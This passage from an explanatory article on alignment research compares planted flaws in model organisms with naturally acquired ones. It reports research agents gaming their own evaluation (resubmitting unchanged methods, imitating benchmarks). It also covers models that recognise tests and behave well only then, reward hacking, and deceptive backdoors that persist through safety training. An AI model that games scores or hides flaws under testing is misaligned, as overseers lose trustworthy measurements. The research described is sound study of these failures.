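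To look for side effects, they tested knowledge, truthfulness and willingness to help with harmful requests. The average score on StrongREJECT, which measures the last of these, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The increase is small in absolute terms but consistent, and a test of the planted flaw alone would have missed it.

### Reducing flaws that nobody planted

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten flaws that ordinary open models already had, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For up to 48 hours, the agents repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and read the scores.

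Each flaw had between three and five benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1. The result on a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third therefore scores 0%, compared with 53% under an ordinary average.

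Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark for each flaw from the agents, as Smith and colleagues had done with a test suite. For all ten flaws, models treated with the agents' top method scored better than the untreated model on the hidden benchmark. Models treated with selected methods also did better than the untreated models in almost all the Petri audits, which use conversations of up to five turns. Methods that the agents had developed on a single benchmark didn't generalize this way.

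Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. For sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs.

The test for side effects covered general knowledge, maths and following instructions. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these lay entirely below the original's, so a method could pass despite a small loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may harm abilities they didn't measure, and that they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

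The researchers also checked for cheating by the agents and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these 39 attempts.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more often that it was being tested. The second check matters because a model that recognises the test can behave well during it and still have the flaw.

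### Are planted flaws easier to remove?

There are good reasons to expect planted flaws to be easier to remove than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training a finished model, which may still have most of its earlier habits. They also know what triggers the behaviour, so they can write examples that correct it precisely. A flaw that a model acquired over the whole of its training may be supported by many kinds of data and tied to something useful, as flattery may be to politeness. Unlike a newly planted flaw, it has also persisted through everything the model learned afterwards.

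Some measurements suggest that planted flaws can fade under training that doesn't target them. After GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues trained that model on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and its exploit rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. This case is unusual because the model was already badly damaged. Training the untreated model organism on the same examples would show how much of the planted flaw fades without a treatment aimed at it. Africa and Mani ran a similar control by training models on their own answers, without selecting or correcting them. Reward hacking became rarer in 70% of these runs, though only by 7.1 points on average.

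But planted flaws aren't always easy to remove. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper that He and colleagues build on, describes planted deceptive behaviour that persisted through safety training. And unplanted flaws can sometimes be easy to reduce. GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading hints 26% of the time before anyone planted a flaw in it. PEARL brought the rate down to 2% in the model with the planted flaw, so the training must have reduced the existing tendency along with the planted one. However, its examples were aimed directly at such hints. When the researchers used general safety examples to treat the model trained on insecure code, it still followed hints 26% of the time, compared with 33% for the original model in that experiment. Knowing exactly what to correct may therefore matter more than whether somebody planted the flaw.

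The results on sycophancy are more worrying, because planting the flaw seems to change which technique works. Earlier research found that ACT and BCT reduce sycophancy in ordinary models, but Africa and Mani found that both usually increase it in model organisms. Their explanation is that an ordinary model usually answers a plain question honestly, so training it to give the same answer under pressure makes it more honest. A model with planted sycophancy often shows the flaw even on the plain question, so the same training spreads it. A developer who relied on the model organisms would have rejected a technique that helps ordinary models.

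None of these studies compares a planted flaw with an unplanted one of the same kind and strength. To do that, researchers could choose a model that is already sycophantic and plant sycophancy in a similar model until both show it equally often. They should plant it in several ways, including during a stage of broad training, because the training recipe affects how easily techniques find a flaw. They could apply the same technique to every model and record how many examples it takes to halve the sycophancy, which abilities suffer, and how much of the flaw returns after unrelated training. If the planted flaw took 200 examples to halve and the unplanted one took 5,000, researchers could learn little from a technique's success on model organisms about the effort a real repair requires.
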